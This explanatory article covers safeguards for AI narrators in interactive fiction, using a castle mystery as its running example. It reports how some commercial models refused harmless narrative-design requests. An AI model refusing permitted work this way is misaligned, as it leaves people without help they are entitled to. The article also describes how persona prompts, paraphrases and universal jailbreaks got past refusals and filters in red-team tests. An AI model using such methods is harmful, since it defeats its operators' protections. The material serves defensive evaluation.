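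Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama, using prompts that assign the model a persona likely to go along with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time across all three models in the study, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same requests came with no persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, which would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the attempts successful.

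The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measures acting, which is probably what a game would lose first. Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the model's typical position when it answers as the assistant. Most colourful characters lie well below that, so a capped model playing a steward might talk like a consultant.

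Some evidence suggests that a model can keep part of its ability to play a character under capping. With capping, Qwen would still play the information broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. This keeps the player safe, but a broker who is meant to be crooked no longer acts much like a crook.

Capping also requires access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Lu and colleagues did not test any leading commercial models or models that reason before answering.

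### Can the steward be cruel while the model keeps its limits?

SaRFT is the best evidence that a model can be trained to stay in its setting and character. Models trained with it imitated their characters as well as models given ordinary role-play training did, and they refused far more harmful requests. Lu and colleagues found that playing a character other than the assistant doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

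However, models playing villains lost far more of their refusals than models playing other characters, and the demon did worse than the angel. SaRFT's results are averages over ten roles, so they could hide one that did as badly as Freddy Krueger. Yi and colleagues' ranking suggests that strong safety training makes some models worse at playing villains, though it doesn't prove that the training is the cause.

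To be frightening, a cruel steward needs motives, patience and a convincing way of lying, but he doesn't need to recite a working recipe for poison. A ban on real instructions therefore takes very little away from the story. The refusals Zhao and colleagues measured are mostly relevant to limits of this kind.

The rule about children is harder because it forbids something a cruel steward might want to do. A model that narrates the story has an advantage over one that plays only a single character, because it also decides what happens. It can keep the steward cruel and the boy unharmed by letting the steward lock the hayloft and reach for a torch, then having the cook arrive before he lights it.

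The tests of SaRFT and activation capping did not measure that skill. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals, so a narrator that broke off the scene to refuse would have scored well. Yi and colleagues scored the acting but did not check whether it broke any limits. An operator should score the same villain scenes for both acting and staying within limits, and include scenes in which the player urges the steward on.

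## How well do filters hold when people try to get past them?

Training makes a narrator model less likely to write a forbidden passage, but a persistent player may still get it to write one. A filter gives the operator a second defence that doesn't depend on which character the narrator is playing.

An input filter checks what the player typed before the narrator receives it, and an output filter checks the narrator's passage before the player sees it. If the output filter blocks a passage, the system can have the narrator write new versions until one passes, a method known as rejection sampling. In the castle, the first draft might have the steward burn the hayloft with the page boy inside. The filter blocks that draft, and in the next one the cook arrives in time.

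### Choosing a threshold

Most filters give each passage a score, roughly the estimated probability that it breaks the rule. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it.

Suppose the scene of the page boy counting candles scores 0.1%, the scene of the boy hiding from the steward scores 2%, and the scene of the boy trapped in the fire scores 70%. A threshold of 5% blocks only the fire scene. A threshold of 1% also blocks the harmless hiding scene, but it would catch an indirectly described injury that scored 3%. Lowering the threshold therefore lets fewer harmful scenes through but blocks more harmless ones, and only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

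If the scores were accurate probabilities, the best threshold would depend only on the cost of each error. Let *M* be the cost of missing a violation and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless passage. Blocking a passage with score *p* is worthwhile if:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

An operator who considers one miss as bad as 99 needless blocks should therefore set the threshold at 1%. Real scores are less reliable than this calculation assumes, especially for text written to mislead the filter, so developers usually choose a threshold by trying several on labelled examples.

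### A story in which nobody gets hurt

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a filter meant to enforce a rule much like the castle's ban on harming children. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write a fourth in which nobody was injured. They wanted to practise for situations where a single failure would be catastrophic, and they chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

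GPT-Neo-2.7B, fine-tuned on fan fiction, wrote the stories. The filter was DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model fine-tuned to score each new sentence in the context of the previous three. Both models are weak by current standards.

A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The harm had to be at least as bad as a cut or bruise. Illness and death also counted.

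More than 100 people labelled passages, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and "unsure" counted as yes in training. Most training passages received one label. For the final tests, two people labelled each passage without the "unsure" option, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary passages and 10% of the passages that people had written to fool the filter.

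### Three rounds of adversarial training

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong, training the model on them, and then searching again. Ziegler and colleagues began with 166,210 labelled passages, about a tenth of them injurious. They then collected three further sets of training examples:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages that they thought were injurious but the filter scored as harmless.
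2. GPT-3 paraphrased passages from the first round, and the team kept 12,514 versions that the filter still accepted.
3. Contractors used an editing tool to rewrite injurious passages, which added 4,904 examples.

Labellers then checked the new passages against the definition. They judged only 46% of the first set and 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious, so many of the apparent failures were not failures.

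To measure the effect of each round, the team trained four filters on the same number of passages, replacing some ordinary passages with adversarial ones. They had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. For each filter, they used the lowest threshold at which people still chose the filtered sentence about half the time.

The thresholds were about 0.2%, so the filter blocked a sentence even if it estimated the chance of an injury at only one in 500. By the formula above, a threshold this low would suit an operator who would accept about 500 needless blocks to prevent one injury.

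| Training examples | Injurious passages missed | Harmless passages blocked | Filtered text preferred (50% means no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With contractors' passages | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The final filter missed fewer than one injurious passage in a thousand, with no significant loss of judged quality. The two misses were both debatable. In one, a character tells a friend that he "didn't look so good" when they last met, which could mean he was hurt or ill, or just drunk.

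Adversarial training made no clear difference to these results on ordinary text, but it made the filter harder to fool. The next table shows the average time a contractor needed to find an injurious passage that the filter accepted.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

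### Why a nearly perfect filter failed within an hour

The ordinary test measures only how the filter performs on average. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that, with redrawing, about one in 45,000 sentences that pass the final filter would describe an injury. In a game that generates 50 sentences per session, about one session in 900 would contain an injury.

Contractors took only 26 minutes on average to find a mistake this rare, because they could search for such a sentence instead of waiting for one to appear by chance.

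The ordinary test also couldn't detect the improvement from adversarial training. The first and last filters each missed two passages in that test, although people needed twice as long to get past the last one. With only two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

The time needed to get past a filter depends on who is attacking. Most of the contractors' successes were borderline cases in which the text only implied an injury. One researcher, using the same tool, took about an hour to get the final filter to accept a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. Worse failures may therefore be possible even when an operator's hired testers find only borderline ones.

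Redwood later concluded that the classifier wasn't robust and said its first announcement had been too positive. At a threshold of 50%, the filter would have accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites. Much of the protection therefore seems to have come from the very low threshold Redwood used, rather than from the filter's ability to classify these passages correctly.

The team also suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. If so, attackers with a different style would get past it more easily than the doubled times suggest. Redwood thought that a larger model, more frequent retraining and more training on blatant failures might have helped, but moved on to simpler tasks without testing this.

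### One correct block in eleven

A filter that misses almost nothing can still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. About 2.4% of the ordinary test passages were injurious, and the final filter blocked 24.5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 passages, this gives:

| | Passages | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious | 2,400 | about 2,398 | about 2 |
| Harmless | 97,600 | about 23,900 | about 73,700 |

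The filter blocks about 26,300 passages in total, and only 9% of these blocks are correct. In general:

share of blocks that are correct = *r*(1 − *FN*) / [*r*(1 − *FN*) + (1 − *r*)*FP*]

Here *r* is the share of passages that break the rule, *FN* is the false negative rate and *FP* is the false positive rate. As *r* falls, a smaller share of the filter's blocks are correct, even if the filter stays the same. In a less violent game, where someone was injured in only one passage in a thousand, about 0.4% of this filter's blocks would be correct.

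An operator therefore shouldn't treat a block as evidence that the player did something wrong. If the castle game suspended players after three blocks, most of the suspended players would probably have been playing normally.

### When redrawing hides the mistakes

When a filter checks the narrator's output, players don't notice most of the times it blocks harmless text. The narrator can describe a scene in many acceptable ways, so another version replaces the blocked one. This is how the Redwood filter could block a quarter of harmless text without lowering the judged quality.

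The operator still pays to generate the discarded drafts. During rejection sampling, the Redwood filters rejected 50% to 60% of sentences, so each accepted sentence took about two to two and a half drafts on average. The rejection rate was higher than in the ordinary test because violent scenes needed many more attempts than quiet ones.

In a few scenes, the filter rejected all 100 drafts. One of these scenes opened with the smell of blood and rotting flesh. A murder mystery needs scenes like this, for example when someone finds the cook's body, so a filter could have a good average quality score and still fail at the most important moments.

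Redrawing also gives the filter more chances to miss a real violation. Suppose a player has steered the castle story so far toward the fire that every draft harms the boy. If the filter misses 0.08% of such drafts, as it did on ordinary text, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmful draft gets through within 100 drafts is about 8%. A limit of five drafts lowers that to about 0.4%. If the filter rejects all five, the system could use a passage the author wrote in advance, such as one in which rain puts out the torch.

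If an input filter blocks the player's text, however, there is nothing to redraw. The player typed one particular sentence and now has to rephrase it or give up. If an input filter made as many mistakes as Redwood's output filter, a player who typed ten harmless lines would have only a 6% chance of getting all ten accepted. (Players of AI Dungeon complained about needless blocks after Latitude added a filter in 2021.)

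An operator can therefore filter output much more strictly than input. If the player's text looks suspicious but isn't clearly forbidden, the narrator can still receive it and have the attempted action fail in the story. The output filter then checks the result.

### Filters for dangerous knowledge

More recent work focuses on stopping models from giving people dangerous scientific information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built for this. The constitution is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

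A language model uses the list to write large numbers of harmless and harmful examples. Other steps translate, paraphrase and disguise them, and the developers train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. In a game, a passage that stopped mid-sentence would make the block obvious, so an operator who wants to replace a blocked passage with a new one has to hold each passage back until the filter has checked all of it.

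Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on most questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody submitted an approach that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

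The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would be too many refusals for a usable product. The team then expanded the list of harmless content, retrained the classifiers and set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Redwood had also set a limit on lost quality first, then made its filter as strict as that limit allowed.

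In automated tests, 86% of attacks succeeded without the improved filters, compared with 4.4% with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also required 23.7% more computation.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, reports on a week-long public test of a protected model. The protections held for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants or teams had obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants made more than 300,000 attempts and had feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have. Even so, as in Redwood's experiment, determined people quickly found a failure in a system that had done very well in earlier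 tests.

### A cheaper version that is harder to break

The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) check the whole exchange. The older output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss text that is harmful only because of what it answers. In the castle story, "He barred the door and went down to supper" is harmless by itself, but not if the player has just put the page boy in a burning hayloft.

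A larger classifier reading every exchange would be expensive, so they added a cheap first check. Because this check only sends suspicious exchanges to a better classifier, its false alarms don't reach the user. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that works on the activations the protected model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

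final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The next table compares four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious breaches found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
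| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, assuming the older design still added about 24%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. A fairer comparison is with the older design's rate of 0.073% in their own table, which shows a much smaller improvement.

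The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious breach, after 30 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The designs also protected different models, and the payments and questions changed between some of the tests.

No one in the paid programme found an attack on the third design that got every question answered as fully as an unprotected model would answer it. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. There was a similar gap between Redwood's contractors and its researchers.

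An operator that rents its narrator model usually can't build such a probe, for the same reason it can't use activation capping. It can still have the filter read the player's line together with the passage, and reserve the more compute-intensive check for suspicious exchanges.

### From chemistry to the castle

These results apply most directly to the ban on real instructions, such as a recipe for the steward's poison, because these filters screen for that kind of text. The operator should still expect a false positive rate above 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved filters increased needless refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and a mystery about poison will touch on chemistry more often than average traffic does.

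The results are much less informative about the rule that no child comes to physical harm, partly because success in the Anthropic tests meant an attack that worked on nearly every question. The tests used that definition because someone making a weapon would need many accurate answers. The most successful attacker of the prototype still got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, across several attempts. For the castle's operator, even one passage in which a child is hurt is a failure.

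Disguising a request also has less of a downside for an attacker in fiction. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of hiding dangerous requests and found that both lowered the protected model's accuracy on difficult science questions, from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and still receive a wrong answer. But an injury in a story doesn't have to be accurate, and a hint can be as upsetting as a description.

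A filter can also perform very differently on different kinds of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, on harmful content and on hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. The classifier caught 85% of the harmful content and 54% of the hidden instructions, and it wrongly blocked about a tenth of the harmless material in each test set. Operators therefore can't assume that a filter's published error rates will hold for their own stories.

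### Moderation models reading fiction

*YouthSafe* (2025) presents a safety classifier for young people's conversations with AI. The classifier wrongly flagged role-play with characters such as Deadpool and the film killer Michael Myers because it reacted to words like "murder", even though the violence was plainly part of a fantasy. It also missed subtle cases in which an AI character dismissed a young person's feelings or influenced a decision. A filter could therefore block a fictional murder scene but allow a passage in which a friendly character manipulates the player.

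*GLiGuard* (2026) reports a related mistake, in which the classifier treats mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing harm. But some of the apparent false positives came from questionable labels in the benchmark, which marked prompts about lethal methods or covert poisoning as safe. Operators have to decide what counts as a violation before they can measure a filter's error rate.

Operators may also have to deal with filters they didn't choose. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests how well commercial AI tools help people design interactive narratives. One image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected four harmless design requests as cybersecurity violations, and rejected them again when the testers repeated them. A game built on such a model could lose a scene because of a rule unrelated to the game's own rules.

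Models seldom seem to refuse difficult literature. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), six models refused 27 of 20,400 tests involving restricted books and 3 of 20,400 involving other books. These figures count the models' own refusals, not blocks by a separate filter, and the books already existed. An unfinished story is harder to judge because the player can still change where it goes.

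*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI companions that play a friend or partner respond over the course of a conversation. A simulated user pressured ten models in 1,300 invented situations. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations contained an unsafe reply, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first reply was acceptable.

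Existing filters did poorly on harms specific to relationships, such as control and manipulation. Liao and colleagues trained a filter, CompanionGuard, which scored 68 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms across categories. The general-purpose filter gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 37, even when given the team's definitions of harm. CompanionGuard had an advantage because it was trained on failures from the team's own benchmark, and it still made many mistakes.

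The filter's training examples were built in a way that would suit interactive narratives. Each conversation that went wrong provided two examples. The safe example ends with the last reply before the first unsafe one, and the unsafe example continues through that unsafe reply. The filter can then learn where a gradually changing conversation becomes unsafe.

For the castle mystery, one such pair could be the story up to the moment the steward reaches for the torch, and the same story with the next passage added, in which the boy burns. But the operator would need to write its own labels. CompanionGuard treats manipulation as a harm because the companion is manipulating a real user, whereas the steward has to manipulate the cook for the mystery to work.

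## Can restricting the model's choice of words keep a story within bounds?

Constrained decoding prevents the narrator model from generating banned words, whereas an output filter checks the text after the model has generated it.

### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. The system then uses these probabilities to pick one token and add it to the text, a process called decoding.

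The system can take the most probable token at every step, or it can draw each token at random according to the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with the opening "Once upon a time", which the first method continues with a young girl in a small village and the second with rivers that run backwards.

Suppose the narrator of the castle story, set in the 1300s, has written "She lit the", and only four words can come next: "torch" (probability 0.5), "lamp" (0.3), "bulb" (0.15) and "candle" (0.05). The operator wants to keep electricity out of the story.

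### Banning the bulb

A hard constraint sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Researchers call this token masking:

*P*′(*v*) = *P*(*v*) / *Z* if token *v* is allowed, and 0 if it is not

*Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Without "bulb", it is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.85. The new probabilities are 0.59 for "torch", 0.35 for "lamp" and 0.06 for "candle".

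Banning the word "bulb" means it can't appear, whatever the player types. But the model can still describe an electric light in permitted words, as in "She lit the lamp with the switch by the door, and it glowed without a flame." If the operator bans "switch" too, the model can have her press a button. The ban on "bulb" also blocks harmless uses, such as a cook peeling a bulb of garlic.

An experiment by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, shows that models can often convey the same meaning when the usual words for it are banned. The researchers asked four small models to label film reviews as positive or negative, but made them choose from ten substitutes for those words, such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". The models still labelled 76% to 86% of the reviews correctly, compared with 82% to 95% without the restriction.

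Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filtering, because a model can avoid a prohibited word and still give a useful answer. For the same reason, an operator can't rely on banning a word to keep out the idea behind it. However, the researchers supplied the substitutes, so the experiment doesn't show how well models find their own.

### What a mask can guarantee

A mask can also enforce a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid text. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains that a program called a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies renting out models often didn't provide at the time. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) notes that OpenAI and others now offer to enforce JSON themselves. JSON is a common format with labelled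 fields that other programs can read. The benchmark also found that enforcing it can speed up generation by 50%.

In the castle game, the narrator could return a record each turn with fields for the speaker, the place and the story text. The grammar could require the place to be one of the castle's five rooms.

According to *ChopChop* (2025), a method is sound if everything it produces satisfies the constraint, and this guarantee is possible only if a program can reliably check the constraint. The table applies this to the castle.

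| Rule | Can a fixed mask guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| The word "bulb" never appears | Yes |
| The place field contains the name of a room | Yes |
| The steward is really in that room | No, because he moves |
| Nothing electrical exists | No, because many permitted words can describe it |
| No child comes to physical harm | No, because harm can be implied |

Structured output can therefore be valid but false. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. All produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. Three of the models were also tested with the provider enforcing the structure, which changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

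With enforcement, the share of valid output rose by about 10 percentage points for two models but fell from 87% to 81% for the third. The test had only 115 items, so the fall could be due to chance. Still, an operator that relies on a provider's enforcement should check the output.

The list of allowed values has to change as the steward moves, so that the story keeps him in the right room. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) notes that standard constrained decoding assumes a fixed set of constraints, and proposes a set that grows as an AI agent learns new things. Frequent changes can also be slow because many tools take a long time to prepare each new grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) aims to shorten that preparation. Even then, something outside the model has to track where the steward is.

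### Steering instead of banning

Soft guidance doesn't rule any word out. It multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule if the model picks that token:

*P*(*v* | text so far, rule) ∝ *P*(*v* | text so far) × *P*(rule holds at the end | text so far, *v*)

The symbol ∝ means the system then rescales the results to add up to 1. A separate predictor, usually a small model, supplies the last term. The next table uses invented estimates of the chance that the finished sentence will contain nothing electrical.

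| Next word | Original probability | With "bulb" banned | Chance of no electricity | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.663 |
| lamp | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.265 |
| bulb | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| candle | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.070 |

Unlike a ban on "bulb", guidance makes "lamp" less likely, because the text that follows "lamp" often describes an electric one. But guidance still allows "bulb", and over 50 sentences like this one, the word would appear at least once about 10% of the time.

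The formula comes from *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which trained a predictor on unfinished texts so that it could judge how a sentence would turn out. In one test, GPT-2 had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, with the right metre and a proper ending. The plain model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and the model guided by the predictor succeeded 44% of the time. The automatic checker was so strict that Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time.

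Yang and Klein say their method can't fully guarantee the result, because the predictor only makes estimates. They add that a hard constraint could have produced a perfect score on the couplets, since a program can check metre and rhyme word by word. A program can't check formality or topic that way, and most ethical constraints are more like formality and topic than like metre and rhyme.

Earlier methods differ mainly in how they steer the model. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used a small classifier to adjust the model's internal activations several times before it generated each token. They used this method to reduce toxic text and to write stories with a set structure.

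*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small model to predict each token twice, once as if the text were acceptable and once as if it were not. The ratio between the two probabilities shows which kind of text the token belongs to. If "bulb" has a probability of 0.001 in medieval prose and 0.2 in modern prose, and the text so far fits both equally well, the chance that the text is medieval after adding "bulb" is 0.001 / 0.201, or about 0.5%. GeDi was more than 30 times faster than the method of Dathathri and colleagues and made GPT-2 much less toxic without making its writing worse.

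Krause and colleagues also raised the predictor's estimate to a power *ω* to strengthen the steering. With *ω* = 2, the probability of "bulb" in the castle sentence falls from 0.2% to 0.003%. Stronger steering also makes the prose less natural. Lin and Riedl (2021) used this kind of guidance in *Plug-and-Blend* to mix two topics in short stories. As the steering grew stronger, the sentences became less like the base model's normal writing, particularly above twice the usual strength.

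*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) lets the user set logical rules for word choice, such as requiring one word and excluding another. It too controls which words appear but not what they mean together.

Peng and colleagues criticise word-by-word steering because the meaning of a word can depend on the whole sentence or several sentences. Their example is a character who quotes toxic speech to condemn it. In the castle, the cook might repeat the steward's threat against the page boy to warn the guards. A predictor can't determine from the first half of her sentence whether the passage will protect the boy or harm him. An output filter has an advantage here because it checks the whole passage.

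### When local bans distort the whole text

Masking checks whether the next token is allowed, but not how likely the model is to finish the sentence well after it. Suppose the operator has banned "switch" but not "light", since candles give light too. The model writes "He flicked the light", which it would almost always finish with "switch". It then has to use a word it gave a very low probability, such as "ash", and the steward flicks light ash from his sleeve for no reason. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem, where a blocked model has to continue with words that don't reflect what it learned.

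*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. In its example, a model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar allows all 16 strings that start with 1, but only one that starts with 0, 00000. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

With masking, however, the string 00000 comes up half the time. The mask allows either first digit, so half the strings start with 0, and it then forces every later digit in those strings to be 0.

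The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model will go on to write a valid text after it. This is the same as the guidance formula. After a 0, only one of the 16 possible endings is valid, so 0 gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. After a 1, every ending is valid, so 1 gets a weight of 1/2, or 16/32. Rescaling these weights gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

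Nobody can calculate this chance exactly for real text because there are too many possible endings. Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small predictor that learns from 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar. On formal expressions and database queries, this brought the probabilities four to five times closer to the ideal than masking alone, and generation took at most 25% longer. A method that repeatedly resamples and adjusts its probabilities was up to 20 times slower than masking, and its results were further from the ideal.

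Other methods let the model undo a choice or train it for the constraint:

- *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) has a checker reject bad tokens as they appear and lets the model go back a few steps. In its tests, this improved accuracy without making the outputs noticeably more alike.
- *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the grammar already in force and rewards it for complete outputs, so that it can learn to avoid choices that lead to poor endings.

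Rejection sampling also avoids the distortion, but it requires generating drafts that are then discarded. The tests of the other corrections used formal languages with a clear definition of valid text, so they don't show whether any of them would improve a story.

### Does a constraint make the writing worse?

Several studies have found that models reason less accurately when they have to use a strict format. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most of the loss arises because the comparisons used different prompts and formats. They tested open models on mathematics and letter puzzles with and without constraints, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. The constrained versions did as well or better, and ruling out invalid answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points.

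They also prove that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, provided the constraint allows that answer. At each step, masking divides the answer's probability by *Z*, which is never more than 1. In the digits example, masking distorted the distribution by giving all the probability from the invalid strings to 00000, but it didn't lower the probability of any valid string.

Some of the evidence is unfavourable. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites a study of very small models in which enforcing a format made every output valid but made the answers less accurate. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints can make programs less correct, and attributes this to a mismatch between the constraint, the desired program and what the model would normally write.

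A story has no single correct continuation, so an operator can take little reassurance from the proof. Its condition is still useful, because a constraint does harm when it excludes the passage the author would have wanted. An operator who bans "current" and "charge" to keep out electricity also prevents the model from using those words for a current in the moat or a charge by the knights.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tested large word bans on creative writing, aiming to remove clichés that models overuse. A simple token ban can also block harmless words. If the model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" blocks every word that begins with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, GPT-5's score for the writing quality of Gemma 3 12B fell from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

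Their alternative waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10<sup>−10*s*</sup>

The setting *s* runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (effectively a complete ban). This method removed all the banned patterns and kept the quality at least as high as before, but going back so often slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. A list of anachronisms for one castle could be much shorter.

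### Pressure from the player

No published study seems to test masking or guidance in interactive stories against hostile players. Lin and Riedl steered topics but did not include an adversary. *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) generated stories under several requirements at once, such as including a curious child and a small village. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) used penalties to make alternative versions of a story less alike, but neither paper tested safety.

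Paech and colleagues ran the closest test, asking models for short stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. With *s* at 0.4, their method removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt demanded them. They intended this, because someone who asks for an essay about tapestries should get the word "tapestry". An operator who wants a ban to hold against players would need the complete ban.

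Guidance has a similar weakness even if its predictor makes no new mistakes. Suppose a player keeps insisting on a light bulb until the narrator's own probability for "bulb" rises from 15% to 90%, with 5% left for "torch", 4% for "lamp" and 1% for "candle". With the same estimates as before, guidance now gives "bulb" a probability of about 10%, up from 0.2%, while a mask would still give it zero.

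More generally, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that output can be valid in form and still malicious.

A mask also restricts only what the narrator writes. If the player types that the great hall is full of light bulbs, the narrator can accept the claim by describing how brightly the hall now shines.

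## Does it help if a program keeps the facts and the model writes the prose?

A narrator model can accept the player's claim about the light bulbs because there is no record outside the model to check it against. Some systems therefore have a separate program keep the facts, as a planning system does, while the model interprets what the player types and writes the prose. Researchers call these systems neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network with explicit facts and rules.

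### From the player's sentence to the next passage

A turn has four steps:

1. The program sends the model the player's text, the current facts and a list of changes that it can make to them.
2. The model translates the text into one or more of those changes, or reports that nothing changes.
3. The program checks each proposed change against its record. It applies the change if the preconditions hold and otherwise leaves the record alone.
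4. The model receives the result and writes a passage about it.

Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, write the process before the narration as two formulas:

Σ = *ν*(*w*, *α*)

*w*′ = Result\*(*w*, Σ)

Here *w* is the current set of facts and *α* is the player's text. The experience manager's method, *ν*, turns them into a list of changes, Σ, and Result\* applies those changes in order, producing the new facts, *w*′. The player's text can affect the facts only through *ν*. If the manager rejects a proposal, Σ is empty and the facts stay the same.

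Suppose the player in the castle mystery is standing in the courtyard and claims to have taken the tower key yesterday.

| Step | Done by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Model | Proposes the action "take the key" |
| Check | Program | Finds that the action requires the player to be in the tower, but the record says courtyard |
| Update | Program | Changes nothing, so (key, in, tower) remains true |
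| Narrate | Model | Learns that the player has no key and describes an empty pocket |

The check compares only recorded locations, so persuasive wording doesn't affect it. It needs only the key's current location, not a record of what happened yesterday.

The player's wording can still affect how the model translates it for the program. If the model proposes searching the player's pockets, the key stays in the tower. A broader change, such as "the key is now with the player", is riskier because the program may apply it without checking where the player is.

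### Three permitted changes

PAYADOR, a system for text adventures, relies on broad changes like this instead of a separate action for every verb. Whether a player unlocks a door or smashes the lock, the program opens the passage.

In *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues tested a version that allowed three changes: moving an item, opening a blocked passage and moving the player. Eight people each played two short scenarios. Four players used English and four used Spanish. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash for half the players and Llama 3 70B for the rest.

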